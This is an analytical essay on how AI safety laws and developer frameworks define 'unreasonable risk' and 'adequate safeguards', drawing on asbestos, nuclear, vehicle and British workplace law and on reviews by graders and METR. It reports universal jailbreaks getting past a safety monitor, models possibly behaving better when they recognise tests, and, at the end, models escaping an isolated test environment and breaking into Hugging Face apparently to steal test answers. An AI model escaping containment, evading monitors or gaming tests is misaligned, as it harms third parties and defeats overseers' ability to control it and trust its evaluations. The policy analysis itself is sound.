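Governor Kathy Hochul sought to replace the entire bill, not to improve the definition. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), she proposed substituting the exact wording of California's weaker 2025 law, and legislators then negotiated some of their own measures back in. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that she threatened to veto the bill otherwise. The restored measures did not include the ban.

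The New York State Senate's amending bill repealed the whole article, substituted a new one, and cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent. A trace of the old duty remains in the opening findings, where lawmakers say that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but no operative clause requires that care.

Under the new article, as in California, a developer could conclude that a model carries a serious risk, report this accurately and release the model anyway, unless its own framework forbade the release. Someone hurt by the model could still sue for negligence, and a court would then have to decide what was reasonable.

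### The FRONTIER Act counts benefits

The federal FRONTIER Act would settle one of the choices that the state bills left open. Its lead sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, promised developers "clear rules of the road" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). As of September, the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

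The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the phrase "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" rather than "unreasonable risk". It defines this as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk". Assessors must consider the likelihood and size of both the benefits and the risks. This is the developer's reading in the invented example, and the Act is clearer than the state bills on whether benefits count.

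But the definition is easy to satisfy because it compares a model's total benefits with its total risk. If each life is valued at $10 million, as in the invented figures, benefits of $500 million a year would outweigh the risk until the yearly chance of killing 1,000 people rose above 1 in 20. A model worth more than $10 billion a year would pass even if it were certain to kill 1,000 people every year. The bill does not require assessors to use this valuation, and few people would accept the last result. An assessor could avoid that result by giving large disasters extra weight, but the definition does not specify how much.

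Hand's test is stricter than the FRONTIER Act's definition when a model is useful, because it requires every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Under the Act's definition, a developer with a very valuable model could skip the $100,000 filter and still have acceptable mitigation, while a developer with an equally dangerous but less valuable model might need the filter.

The definition also leaves open whose benefits count. Benefits might include the developer's profits, or only gains to the public. They could go mainly to paying users while the risk falls on everyone. The bill, like the state laws, counts only "foreseeable and material" risks as catastrophic, so an assessor could dismiss a small chance of an enormous disaster as immaterial before weighing it.

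Independent verification organisations, private bodies licensed by the Department of Commerce, would do much of the interpretation. The largest developers, those with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI over three years, would each have to hire one. Each applicant for a licence would propose its own benchmarks and methods, so two licensed verifiers could value benefits differently, and a developer could hire the one whose method suited it. The official who grants the licences could prevent some of this by rejecting plans that value benefits too generously.

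A verifier would lose its licence if the models it verified failed to reach acceptable levels of mitigation, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This is a good incentive in principle, but the failure would be hard to prove. A model with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing a disaster would probably go decades without causing one, and so would a model ten times as dangerous.

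A different test would apply in an emergency. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a catastrophic risk that is present or impending. That definition does not mention benefits, so the Secretary might suspend a model because of a danger that a verifier found acceptable given how useful the model is.

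Even the bill's supporters do not always describe the test as a balance of risk against benefit. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill for setting "one public standard", the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk. That description does not indicate that a model's benefits could make weak mitigation acceptable.

### Asbestos and the two meanings of one statute

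Chemicals regulation shows that the meaning of "unreasonable risk" depends heavily on whether regulators weigh benefits. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to restrict a chemical that presented an "unreasonable risk of injury to health or the environment". Congress did not define the phrase, but it required the agency to consider a chemical's benefits and the economic effects of a rule, and to use the "least burdensome" measure that gave adequate protection.

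In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA banned almost all products containing asbestos. It estimated that the ban would cost $450 million to $800 million and save 202 lives, or 148 if it discounted future benefits. Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) a federal appeals court struck down most of the ban.

The judges accepted that asbestos causes cancer, but objected that the EPA had not shown that milder measures would fail and had not properly examined the dangers of substitutes, such as brakes that might work less well. They also thought that parts of the ban cost far too much. By the agency's own figures, banning asbestos pipe would save three lives at $43 million to $76 million each, and banning asbestos shingles would save about a third of one life for at least $23 million. The court remarked that toothpicks would kill more than twice as many people over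 the same period as the bans on pipe, shingles and roof coatings would save.

The EPA did not complete another ban on an existing chemical under that section for the next 25 years. In 2016 Congress amended the act and deleted the "least burdensome" requirement. The agency must now decide whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors", and it must include risks to groups who are especially exposed or susceptible. It considers costs only afterwards, when it chooses how to remove the risk. In 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported.

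The statute has used the words "unreasonable risk" throughout, but the EPA had to weigh a chemical's usefulness when applying them before 2016 and has had to ignore it since. If an AI law used the phrase without saying whether to consider usefulness, a developer could cite the asbestos case to argue that the state must weigh benefits against risks. The state could reply that the court relied on requirements that the AI law did not contain.

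The amendment did not end disputes about the phrase. Officials in the first Trump administration judged each use of a chemical separately, so they could find the risk unreasonable for one use but not for another. Under President Biden, the EPA switched to a single judgment for each chemical, and in 2025 it proposed switching back. General-purpose AI models raise the same problem, because a model might be harmless as a writing assistant but dangerous in a virology laboratory.

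### Driverless cars

Car engineers have done more to turn the phrase into a procedure. ISO 26262, an international standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, defines functional safety as the "absence of unreasonable risk" from hazards caused by malfunctions. It defines "unreasonable" by what is unacceptable under society's moral concepts. That definition is hardly more precise than the one in the Californian guide, but engineers rarely have to consult it.

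Engineers rate each hazard for how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how easily the driver could control it. A table converts the three ratings into one of four safety levels, from A to D, or into a finding that ordinary quality management is enough. For example, a total loss of braking at motorway speed could kill people, would matter on most journeys and would be very hard to control, so it gets level D. Level D has the strictest requirements for design and testing, including a target of fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours. Two engineers may still disagree, but they can identify which ratings they disagree about.

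This procedure does not cover everything a driverless car can do wrong. A car may hit a pedestrian because its software misclassified her as a shadow, even though no part malfunctioned, and there may be no driver to take control. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, made the absence of unreasonable risk the overall goal of its safety case in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023). Its engineers use several criteria rather than one number, including comparisons with human crash rates, and people within the company then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Like an AI developer, the company still makes the first decision about its own product.

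Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 specifies the comparison itself. Ministers must set safety principles that aim for driverless cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This leaves some questions open, such as whether a fleet that kills fewer people overall may hit more cyclists, but it rules out comparing driverless cars with drunk drivers or with a rival company's vehicles already on the road.

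These engineers can use human drivers as a baseline, but AI developers have no comparable baseline. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year and police record the deaths, so a company whose cars have driven enough miles can check whether they crash less often than human drivers do. Nobody has a similar record of how often people would cause mass deaths with a pathogen if a particular model did not exist. A legislature could tell AI developers to measure added risk, as the auditor did in the invented example, but the developers would have to estimate the baseline as well as the added risk.

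## "Adequate safeguards": adequate against what

The state laws that passed are concerned with a developer's safeguards, whereas the failed bans were concerned with the risk from its model. Suppose a developer puts a filter in front of its model, and the filter blocks 99% of the harmful requests in a test. Someone deciding whether the filter is adequate could have any of four standards in mind:

- a measured test result, such as blocking at least 98% of a fixed set of requests;
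- a residual level of risk, meaning the danger that remains while the filter is working;
- parity with other developers, so that the filter must be as good as their filters;
- the best that is practicable, so that the developer must keep improving the filter until the next improvement would cost too much.

An engineer can check a test result in an afternoon, but estimating residual risk requires forecasting who will try to misuse the model and how hard they will try. A parity standard depends on what other companies do, which the developer does not control. A practicability standard becomes more demanding as safeguards get cheaper, so a filter that was adequate last year can become inadequate even though the danger has not changed.

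### The wording, side by side

SB 53 does not specify which of these standards applies. It requires a developer's framework to cover both the "adequacy of mitigations" and the use of third parties to assess their "effectiveness". A test can show that a safeguard is effective, but "adequate" means effective enough for some purpose, and the statute does not define that purpose. The framework must also cover how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", which suggests a standard of parity.

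The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is clearer. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to adopt mitigations that "ensure the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable", so the standard is the risk that remains after mitigation. But nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, so the Code has signatories define measurable tiers of risk, mainly by what a model can do. In practice, a test result could therefore determine whether a developer meets the standard.

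The developers' own frameworks mix the standards. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety report published with a new model, the test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. "Minimize" suggests reducing the risk as far as practicable, while "sufficiently" suggests stopping once it is small enough. OpenAI's 2025 framework also allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, which adds a standard of parity.

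Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" that, for example, their models will not make small groups significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This standard again concerns residual risk. For its own biological safeguards, Anthropic promises filters at least as robust as the first ones it used, which is closer to a test result. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework allows general release of a model with a dangerous capability only after an internal body has found its safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe enough) adequate.

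The table also includes xAI, whose framework sets an unusually precise limit. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes this limit as a ban on deploying any model that lies more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK.

| Text | Wording | Reading it invites | Who applies it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | "adequacy of mitigations"; "industry-consensus best practices" | Open, with a hint of parity | The developer |
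| EU Code | systemic risks "are acceptable" | Residual risk | The signatory |
| Anthropic's policy | "strong argument"; "meet or exceed" competitors' risk reduction | Residual risk for the industry, partly parity for Anthropic | Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI's framework | "sufficiently minimize" | Residual risk or practicability | Its leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
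| Google DeepMind's framework | an adequate safety case | Residual risk | An internal governance body |
| xAI's framework | at most 50% lying on MASK | Test result | xAI |

### The developer as author

Under a publish-and-follow law like SB 53, the developer writes the standard that the state enforces, so the developer chooses which reading of "adequate" applies to it. It can change that reading later, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days.

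xAI's number shows why a developer might prefer vaguer wording. According to Gallagher, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9% on MASK one week after publishing its 50% limit, and argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model. A later model scored 49%. These events began in August 2025, before SB 53 took effect. Under the new law, a company that exceeded its own number would be easy to sue, whereas a company that had promised only "appropriate" honesty would not be. Outside graders still want numbers: Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones.

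The developer also decides when its duties begin. Google promises new risk evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it released an update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model, that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Gallagher, who writes for the watchdog group the Midas Project, asked whether Google had published new evaluations. A spokesperson first said that the existing ones applied, and later said that Google had carried out additional evaluations. A score that more than doubled seems to be a "material" increase in performance, though it does not prove that the model had become more dangerous, because a mode designed for harder reasoning should score higher on such a test.

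### Anthropic's rewrite

Anthropic's policy used to be the clearest example of a company promising a level of residual risk. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research organisation, describes the 2023 first version as requiring mitigations that would keep catastrophic risk at an "acceptable level". Anthropic would pause if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before its models reached the next level of capability. But according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by one of the company's staff, the policy had always included a warning that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers were not keeping to similar ones.

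In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it would do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and it stopped promising to do the latter alone. Anthropic (2026) explained that its capability thresholds had proved more ambiguous than expected, that governments had been slow to act, and that a single company might be unable to implement the highest safeguards. It argued that if a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, the world may end up less safe.

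Under the current version, Anthropic's obligations depend heavily on its competitors. The commitments in the table apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research, except for the one in the third row, which applies more generally.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay until it can |
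| All competitors with such models have strong safeguards | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A competitor with such a model has weak safeguards | No commitment to delay, though Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause |

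The last row, inferred from what the other commitments leave out, is the most worrying case. If several companies had highly capable models and one of them was careless, Anthropic's promise would be weakest when the total danger was greatest. Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would do little good then. But the meaning of "adequate" would have changed from the danger being low to Anthropic adding little to it.

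The policy has some protections against abuse of this argument. If Anthropic relies heavily on comparing its risks with other developers', its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must explicitly approve the risk report. Anthropic has also promised to admit when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the total risk. An outside firm will check each year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether the resulting safeguards were good enough.

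The rewrite did not directly change what California can enforce. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and said that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. The old promise to pause was therefore never part of the document that Anthropic designated for SB 53. Gallagher complains that the compliance document is much thinner and attaches no binding mitigations to its risk tiers. Anthropic says it has two documents so that the voluntary one can go beyond the law. That is a fair reason, but the public can then enforce only the less ambitious document.

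Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in two senses because it keeps two documents. In its voluntary policy, the term refers to the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic says it handles statutory definitions, such as SB 53's, separately. An attack that killed 60 people could therefore be catastrophic under SB 53's definition but not under the voluntary policy, and an employee who worked with both documents would have to keep track of which definition applied.

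### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity, which roughly means it could automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or find and exploit important vulnerabilities. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this level, but could not rule it out.

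OpenAI had to consider both that people might misuse the model and that the model might be misaligned, meaning it pursued aims OpenAI did not intend, perhaps by sabotaging research inside the company.

OpenAI's own evidence on misuse could support different conclusions depending on what "adequate" means. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, its monitor caught 77.8% of the risky user prompts and 88.8% of the risky responses. Testers who spent 1,375 hours attacking the monitor found six universal jailbreaks, which are methods that reliably get past a safeguard across many requests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, developed one in about 10 hours. Someone who took "adequate" to mean a high test score might have rejected these safeguards. OpenAI judged the remaining risk "sufficiently minimized" because it expected jailbreaks to be hard to discover, could still detect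 and ban people who used them, and could fix any that became public. This argument is reasonable, but OpenAI did not estimate how large the remaining risk was.

The public dispute was about misalignment. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project argued OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against misalignment once a model reached High in cybersecurity. OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release. If so, the company had broken its own framework and therefore California's law.

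OpenAI had already said in the system card that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could give the impression that every High model needed these safeguards before internal use. It explained that it had meant they were necessary only when High capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, and it told Nolan that it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

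This reading mattered because OpenAI would have had little left to argue if the framework required the safeguards. OpenAI was monitoring its staff's use of the model, but only after the event, and it conceded that such monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal risks.

Several critics denied that the wording was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that it did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, reached the same conclusion. These people often criticise OpenAI, so they are not neutral judges. Still, several careful readers interpreted the framework in a way that OpenAI says it never intended.

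Even on OpenAI's reading, the facts were uncertain. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not show the model lacked this ability, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already had the world's best results on tests of autonomous task completion. The model's system card also describes results "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy".

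OpenAI also treated the two uncertainties differently. It classed the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule the capability out, but it treated the misalignment safeguards as not required because it had no evidence of long-range autonomy. If it had applied the cybersecurity approach to autonomy, it would probably have needed the safeguards. There may be good reasons for the difference, but the card does not give any.

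The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI safety, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. A court could plausibly resolve the ambiguity against OpenAI, because judges often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, or in OpenAI's favour, because they are also reluctant to penalise anyone for breaking a rule whose meaning was unclear. SB 53 excuses a false statement about compliance if it was reasonable and made in good faith, but has no similar excuse for failing to follow the framework.

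A related argument began in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked another company's systems. Calvin told Fortune (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines*, 2026) that a model OpenAI was using internally seemed to have met the framework's higher "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. He asked whether the company disputed that.

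### "Adequate protection" in nuclear law

American nuclear law has used the word "adequate" for decades, and a public agency decides what it means before a reactor can operate. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must make sure that a plant provides "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". In 1985 the commission adopted a rule that it would order changes to existing plants only if they made the plants substantially safer and the added safety justified the cost. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sued over the rule.

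In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), a federal appeals court held that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could not consider costs when deciding what adequate protection required. Once a plant had reached that level, the commission could weigh costs before requiring further protection. The court struck down the commission's rule because it blurred these two decisions. The court also accepted that adequate protection does not mean zero risk.

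The commission then revised its rule to keep costs out of the first decision. The Union sued again, arguing among other things that the commission had to define "adequate protection". In 1989 the same court upheld the new rule without requiring a definition. The commission mostly treats compliance with its detailed regulations as evidence that protection is adequate. It has also published a numerical goal that nuclear accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a plant neighbour's risk of prompt accidental death, but it does not treat that goal as the legal definition of adequate protection.

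This standard concerns residual risk, with practicability as an added consideration. It works without a definition because the commission has written thousands of pages of rules and can refuse a licence. California has copied the word "adequate" without the detailed rules or the power to refuse a licence. A developer there can consider cost at any stage of deciding whether its safeguards are adequate, and no official has to agree before it releases the model.

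### "So far as is reasonably practicable"

British safety law relies on practicability instead. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers and other people affected by their work "so far as is reasonably practicable". The courts had already interpreted similar words in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when an unsupported tunnel collapsed. Under that interpretation, an employer must take a precaution unless the money, time and trouble involved are grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. In a prosecution, the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

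This test is stricter than Hand's, under which a precaution can be omitted as soon as it costs more than the harm it would prevent. In applying it, the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's main safety regulator, expects a company to start by following recognised good practice and then consider whether it could do more. Common practice counts only if the regulator thinks it is good, so companies cannot lower the standard by all being careless.

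In 2001 the regulator published figures to guide these judgements:

| Kind of risk | Annual chance | Regulator's view |
|---|---|---|
| Death of an individual worker | Above 1 in 1,000 | Unacceptable in almost all cases |
| Death of an individual member of the public | Above 1 in 10,000 | Unacceptable in almost all cases |
| Death of any individual | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Broadly acceptable |
| One accident that kills 50 people or more | Above 1 in 5,000 | Intolerable |

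Between the upper and lower limits, a company must keep reducing the risk until the next step would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The figures are guidelines rather than law, and the regulator designed the last one for a single major industrial activity. But its threshold for deaths is almost the same as the one in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which starts at more than 50. British officials were willing to supply the kind of number that the American definition lacks.

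### The 99% filter

Suppose the developer tested the filter on 1,000 harmful requests and it blocked 990. On the reading that requires a certain test score, say 98%, the filter is adequate because it scored 99%. But the score depends on the mix of requests. If 900 were blunt and 100 were disguised, the filter might have blocked every blunt one and only 90 of the disguised ones. It would then have scored 90% on a test using only disguised requests, which are the only kind a competent attacker would send.

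To estimate residual risk, suppose that without the filter there would be a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that someone would use the model's help to kill 1,000 people. Suppose also that one successful request is enough, and that each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is then

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

If the developer bans users after 10 attempts, this chance is about 9.6%, and the yearly risk falls to about 1 in 10,500. If users can make 100 attempts, the chance is about 63%, and the yearly risk is about 1 in 1,600. Under the British limit of 1 in 5,000, the filter is tolerable only with the ban. Real attempts are not independent, since someone who finds a jailbreak can use it again, so a real filter could perform much worse.

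Now suppose the developer does ban users after 10 attempts, and a second filter costing $2 million a year would raise the share of blocked requests to 99.9%. The yearly risk would fall from about 1 in 10,500 to about 1 in 100,000. At $10 million per life, the second filter would prevent about $860,000 of expected harm a year. Hand's test would not require the filter, because it costs more than the harm it would prevent. The British test probably would, because a cost about 2.3 times the benefit is hard to call grossly disproportionate when the danger is mass death. If it does, the original filter is inadequate even though the remaining risk is below the limit.

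Whether a filter meets a parity standard depends on what other developers have done. If their filters block 95% of the same requests, this one is more than adequate. If they all install the second filter next year, this one will let through ten times as many harmful requests as theirs.

| Reading | Standard applied | Is the filter adequate? |
|---|---|---|
| Test result | Blocks at least 98% of the mixed test set | Yes |
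| Test result | Blocks at least 98% of disguised requests | No |
| Residual risk | At most 1 in 5,000 a year | Yes with a ban after 10 attempts; no if users have 100 |
| Parity | At least as good as rivals that block 95% | Yes |
| Parity | At least as good as rivals that block 99.9% | No |
| Practicability | Hand's test | Yes |
| Practicability | The British test | Probably not, until the developer adds the second filter |

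Under SB 53, the developer could choose any standard marked "yes", describe it in its framework and comply with it. Under the European Code, the Commission could reply that a limit of 1 in 5,000 was too lenient for a product used by millions of people.

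## Whether developers, evaluators and enforcers agree today

A filter that blocks 99% of harmful requests is adequate on some readings of the word and inadequate on others. The best way to find out whether developers, evaluators and enforcers read it differently would be to give them all the same files on the same models, ask each person separately whether the safeguards are adequate or the risk is material, and measure how much more often they agree than they would by chance. It would also help to ask each person to guess the others' answers, because a developer that wants to obey the law has to predict what an enforcer will say.

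Nobody seems to have published such a study for frontier AI, and the existing evidence is less direct. Rival organisations have graded the same companies' safety frameworks, an outside reviewer has commented on Anthropic's risk reports, and lawyers and officials have argued about how to classify an incident in July 2026.

### Two graders and five companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies about twice a year. For its summer 2026 index, seven experts read files on nine companies and gave them letter grades in six domains, including safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study for the research nonprofit SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frameworks from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria.

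Five companies with published frameworks appear in both exercises. The table also includes framework grades from the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which is closer in date to SaferAI's scores.

| Company | SaferAI, December 2025 | Institute, winter 2025 | Institute, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ |
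| Meta | 21% | D+ | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | C |
| xAI | 16% | D+ | D |

The two graders broadly agree about which companies are ahead. Of the ten possible pairs among these five companies, SaferAI and the winter index rank only Google DeepMind and Meta in opposite order, although the index has ties in four other pairs. The summer grades are a poorer comparison, partly because Anthropic had rewritten its policy by then.

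Stelling and colleagues attribute the graders' disagreement over Google DeepMind and Meta to differences in what they count. SaferAI gives credit only for commitments in the framework itself and marks down discretionary phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", which Google DeepMind uses more than Meta does. Other graders also count safety research and published test results. One of them, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% overall and Meta 5%.

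This explains the gap with AI Lab Watch quite well, but it is less convincing for the institute's grades in the table, which cover only the safety-framework domain. The winter panel put Google DeepMind well ahead in that domain too. Some of the experts may have cared less about a phrase like "if deemed necessary" than SaferAI did. If so, they and SaferAI disagreed about how firm a promise has to be before it counts, which a court would also have to decide under California's law.

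The remaining agreement is less independent than it looks, because for the summer edition the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators for frameworks and drew on evidence that SaferAI supplied, although the institute's own panel did the scoring. Two graders who share indicators and evidence should agree more than two who are given only the word "adequate".

Ratings also depend on how evaluators weight their criteria. SaferAI gives equal weight to how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and governs the whole process, which puts Anthropic first. Averaging only the scores for identifying and analysing risks would put Anthropic third, at 23.5%, behind OpenAI at 30% and Meta at 25%. The institute lets each expert choose the weights within a domain, so two experts could agree on every detail of a framework and still give it different grades.

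The graders agree on the question closest to the legal one, which is whether companies' risk management is adequate. The institute says that even the strongest companies remain far from meeting "adequate safety expectations", and Stelling and colleagues say that a low score probably means that the framework, taken at face value, describes inadequate risk management. However, SaferAI took its criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and calls them aspirational, so a judge might reasonably require less.

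Universal failure is also weak evidence that graders share a reading, because two graders who fail every company would agree just as often by chance. Their agreement does not show whether they would draw the line between adequate and inadequate in the same place.

### How much the graders agree among themselves

The Future of Life Institute publishes the average of its experts' grades and keeps the individual grades confidential. An average of 2.0, which is a C, could come from six experts who all gave a C, or from three who gave an A and three who gave an F. Readers of the index can't tell from such an average whether the experts share an interpretation. Not every expert grades every domain, so averages in different domains may also reflect different people.

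Stelling and colleagues do not report how often their scorers agreed. One researcher scored three of the four dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then checked all the scores, and the team revised them until disagreements were minimal. This is a sensible way to produce good scores, but the revised scores don't show how far the scorers agreed at first. In the Australian nursing-home study, by contrast, both sides recorded their ratings before they conferred.

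SaferAI's team concedes that reasonable evaluators might disagree, for example about whether a framework addresses a criterion "partially" (scored 25%) or "moderately" (50%). The team published a quotation and its reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so others can repeat the scoring.

Even a good score from SaferAI can be hard to interpret. G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, came third with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI openly says that it helped write G42's framework. G42 may have done well because it had learned how SaferAI reads these documents, because SaferAI gives good advice, or because the scorers judged their own organisation's work leniently.

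Stelling and colleagues' most useful conclusion for developers and evaluators is that vague commitments make it difficult to predict what a company will do or to tell whether it has kept its word. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate, and thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The researchers worked through more than 100 pages of frameworks with a detailed checklist. If they could not predict how a developer would apply its own words, an ordinary court is unlikely to find it easier.

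### METR and Anthropic

Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of them. The first was a pilot report on "sabotage risk", the danger that a model acting on its own would contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic judged this risk "very low but not negligible" for two of its 2025 models. METR (2025) reviewed the argument after seeing drafts with and without redactions. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the company's team wrote that it largely agreed with METR's review and an internal one. It did not endorse every concern they raised, but thought more time and discussion could have settled some of the disagreements.

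Later reviews show more clearly where developers and evaluators differ. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, but it found several of the supporting claims weak. The model might have behaved better in tests because it recognised them as tests, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed.

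The split was wider in May, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought the argument overlooked that AI could speed up research a great deal before fully automating it. METR accepted the conclusion but called the report's evidence inadequate to establish it, and would probably have disagreed if it had only that evidence.

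METR changed its mind because, after Opus 4.6 was released, METR's own tests suggested that the model could not automate research in key fields, and there were no public reports of it doing so. The March review had also cited several weeks of public use without a major incident as a reason for some confidence.

This is agreement about the risk but not about how much proof is enough, and laws on frontier AI often depend on the proof. California's statute concerns how a developer reviews its mitigations before it deploys a model, when there are no weeks of public use to look back on. A reviewer as strict as METR might have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on the day of release, based on the report's evidence alone, and accepted it in May.

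The autumn reviews add a disagreement about classification. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold, and Anthropic apparently disagreed. METR had seen a private version of the report and a large amount of other confidential data, so lack of access is not an obvious explanation, although the two could still have weighed the same data differently.

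Despite their differences, developers and evaluators agree on some points. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who wrote that many of METR's conclusions about the speed of the company's research matched his own. He also accepted that Anthropic's many redactions made METR's work harder for others to check.

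Anthropic is sometimes unsure how to apply its own categories. In its 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model had not reached the higher of its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers novel weapons. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Since Anthropic itself found the case close, an outside reviewer who concluded that Mythos 5 had reached the threshold might still be interpreting the threshold the same way.

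These reviews are the best public evidence of how a developer and an evaluator differ, but they come from one pair of organisations on fairly good terms. Anthropic chooses to invite METR, and it could have vetoed *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It did not veto or redact anything, and METR says its conclusions did not change. The outcome followed a familiar pattern, which Zvi Mowshowitz summarises in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* as METR questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low.

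Evaluators' access is improving. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was starting to receive "employee-like" access, and that SecureBio and Accenture were also working as evaluators. If all three assess the same model against the same threshold and publish their answers separately, they will provide the comparison between evaluators that the grading exercises lack.

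### Was the Hugging Face intrusion a "critical safety incident"?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking and confined the models to an isolated environment. The models found a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to steal the answers to the test.

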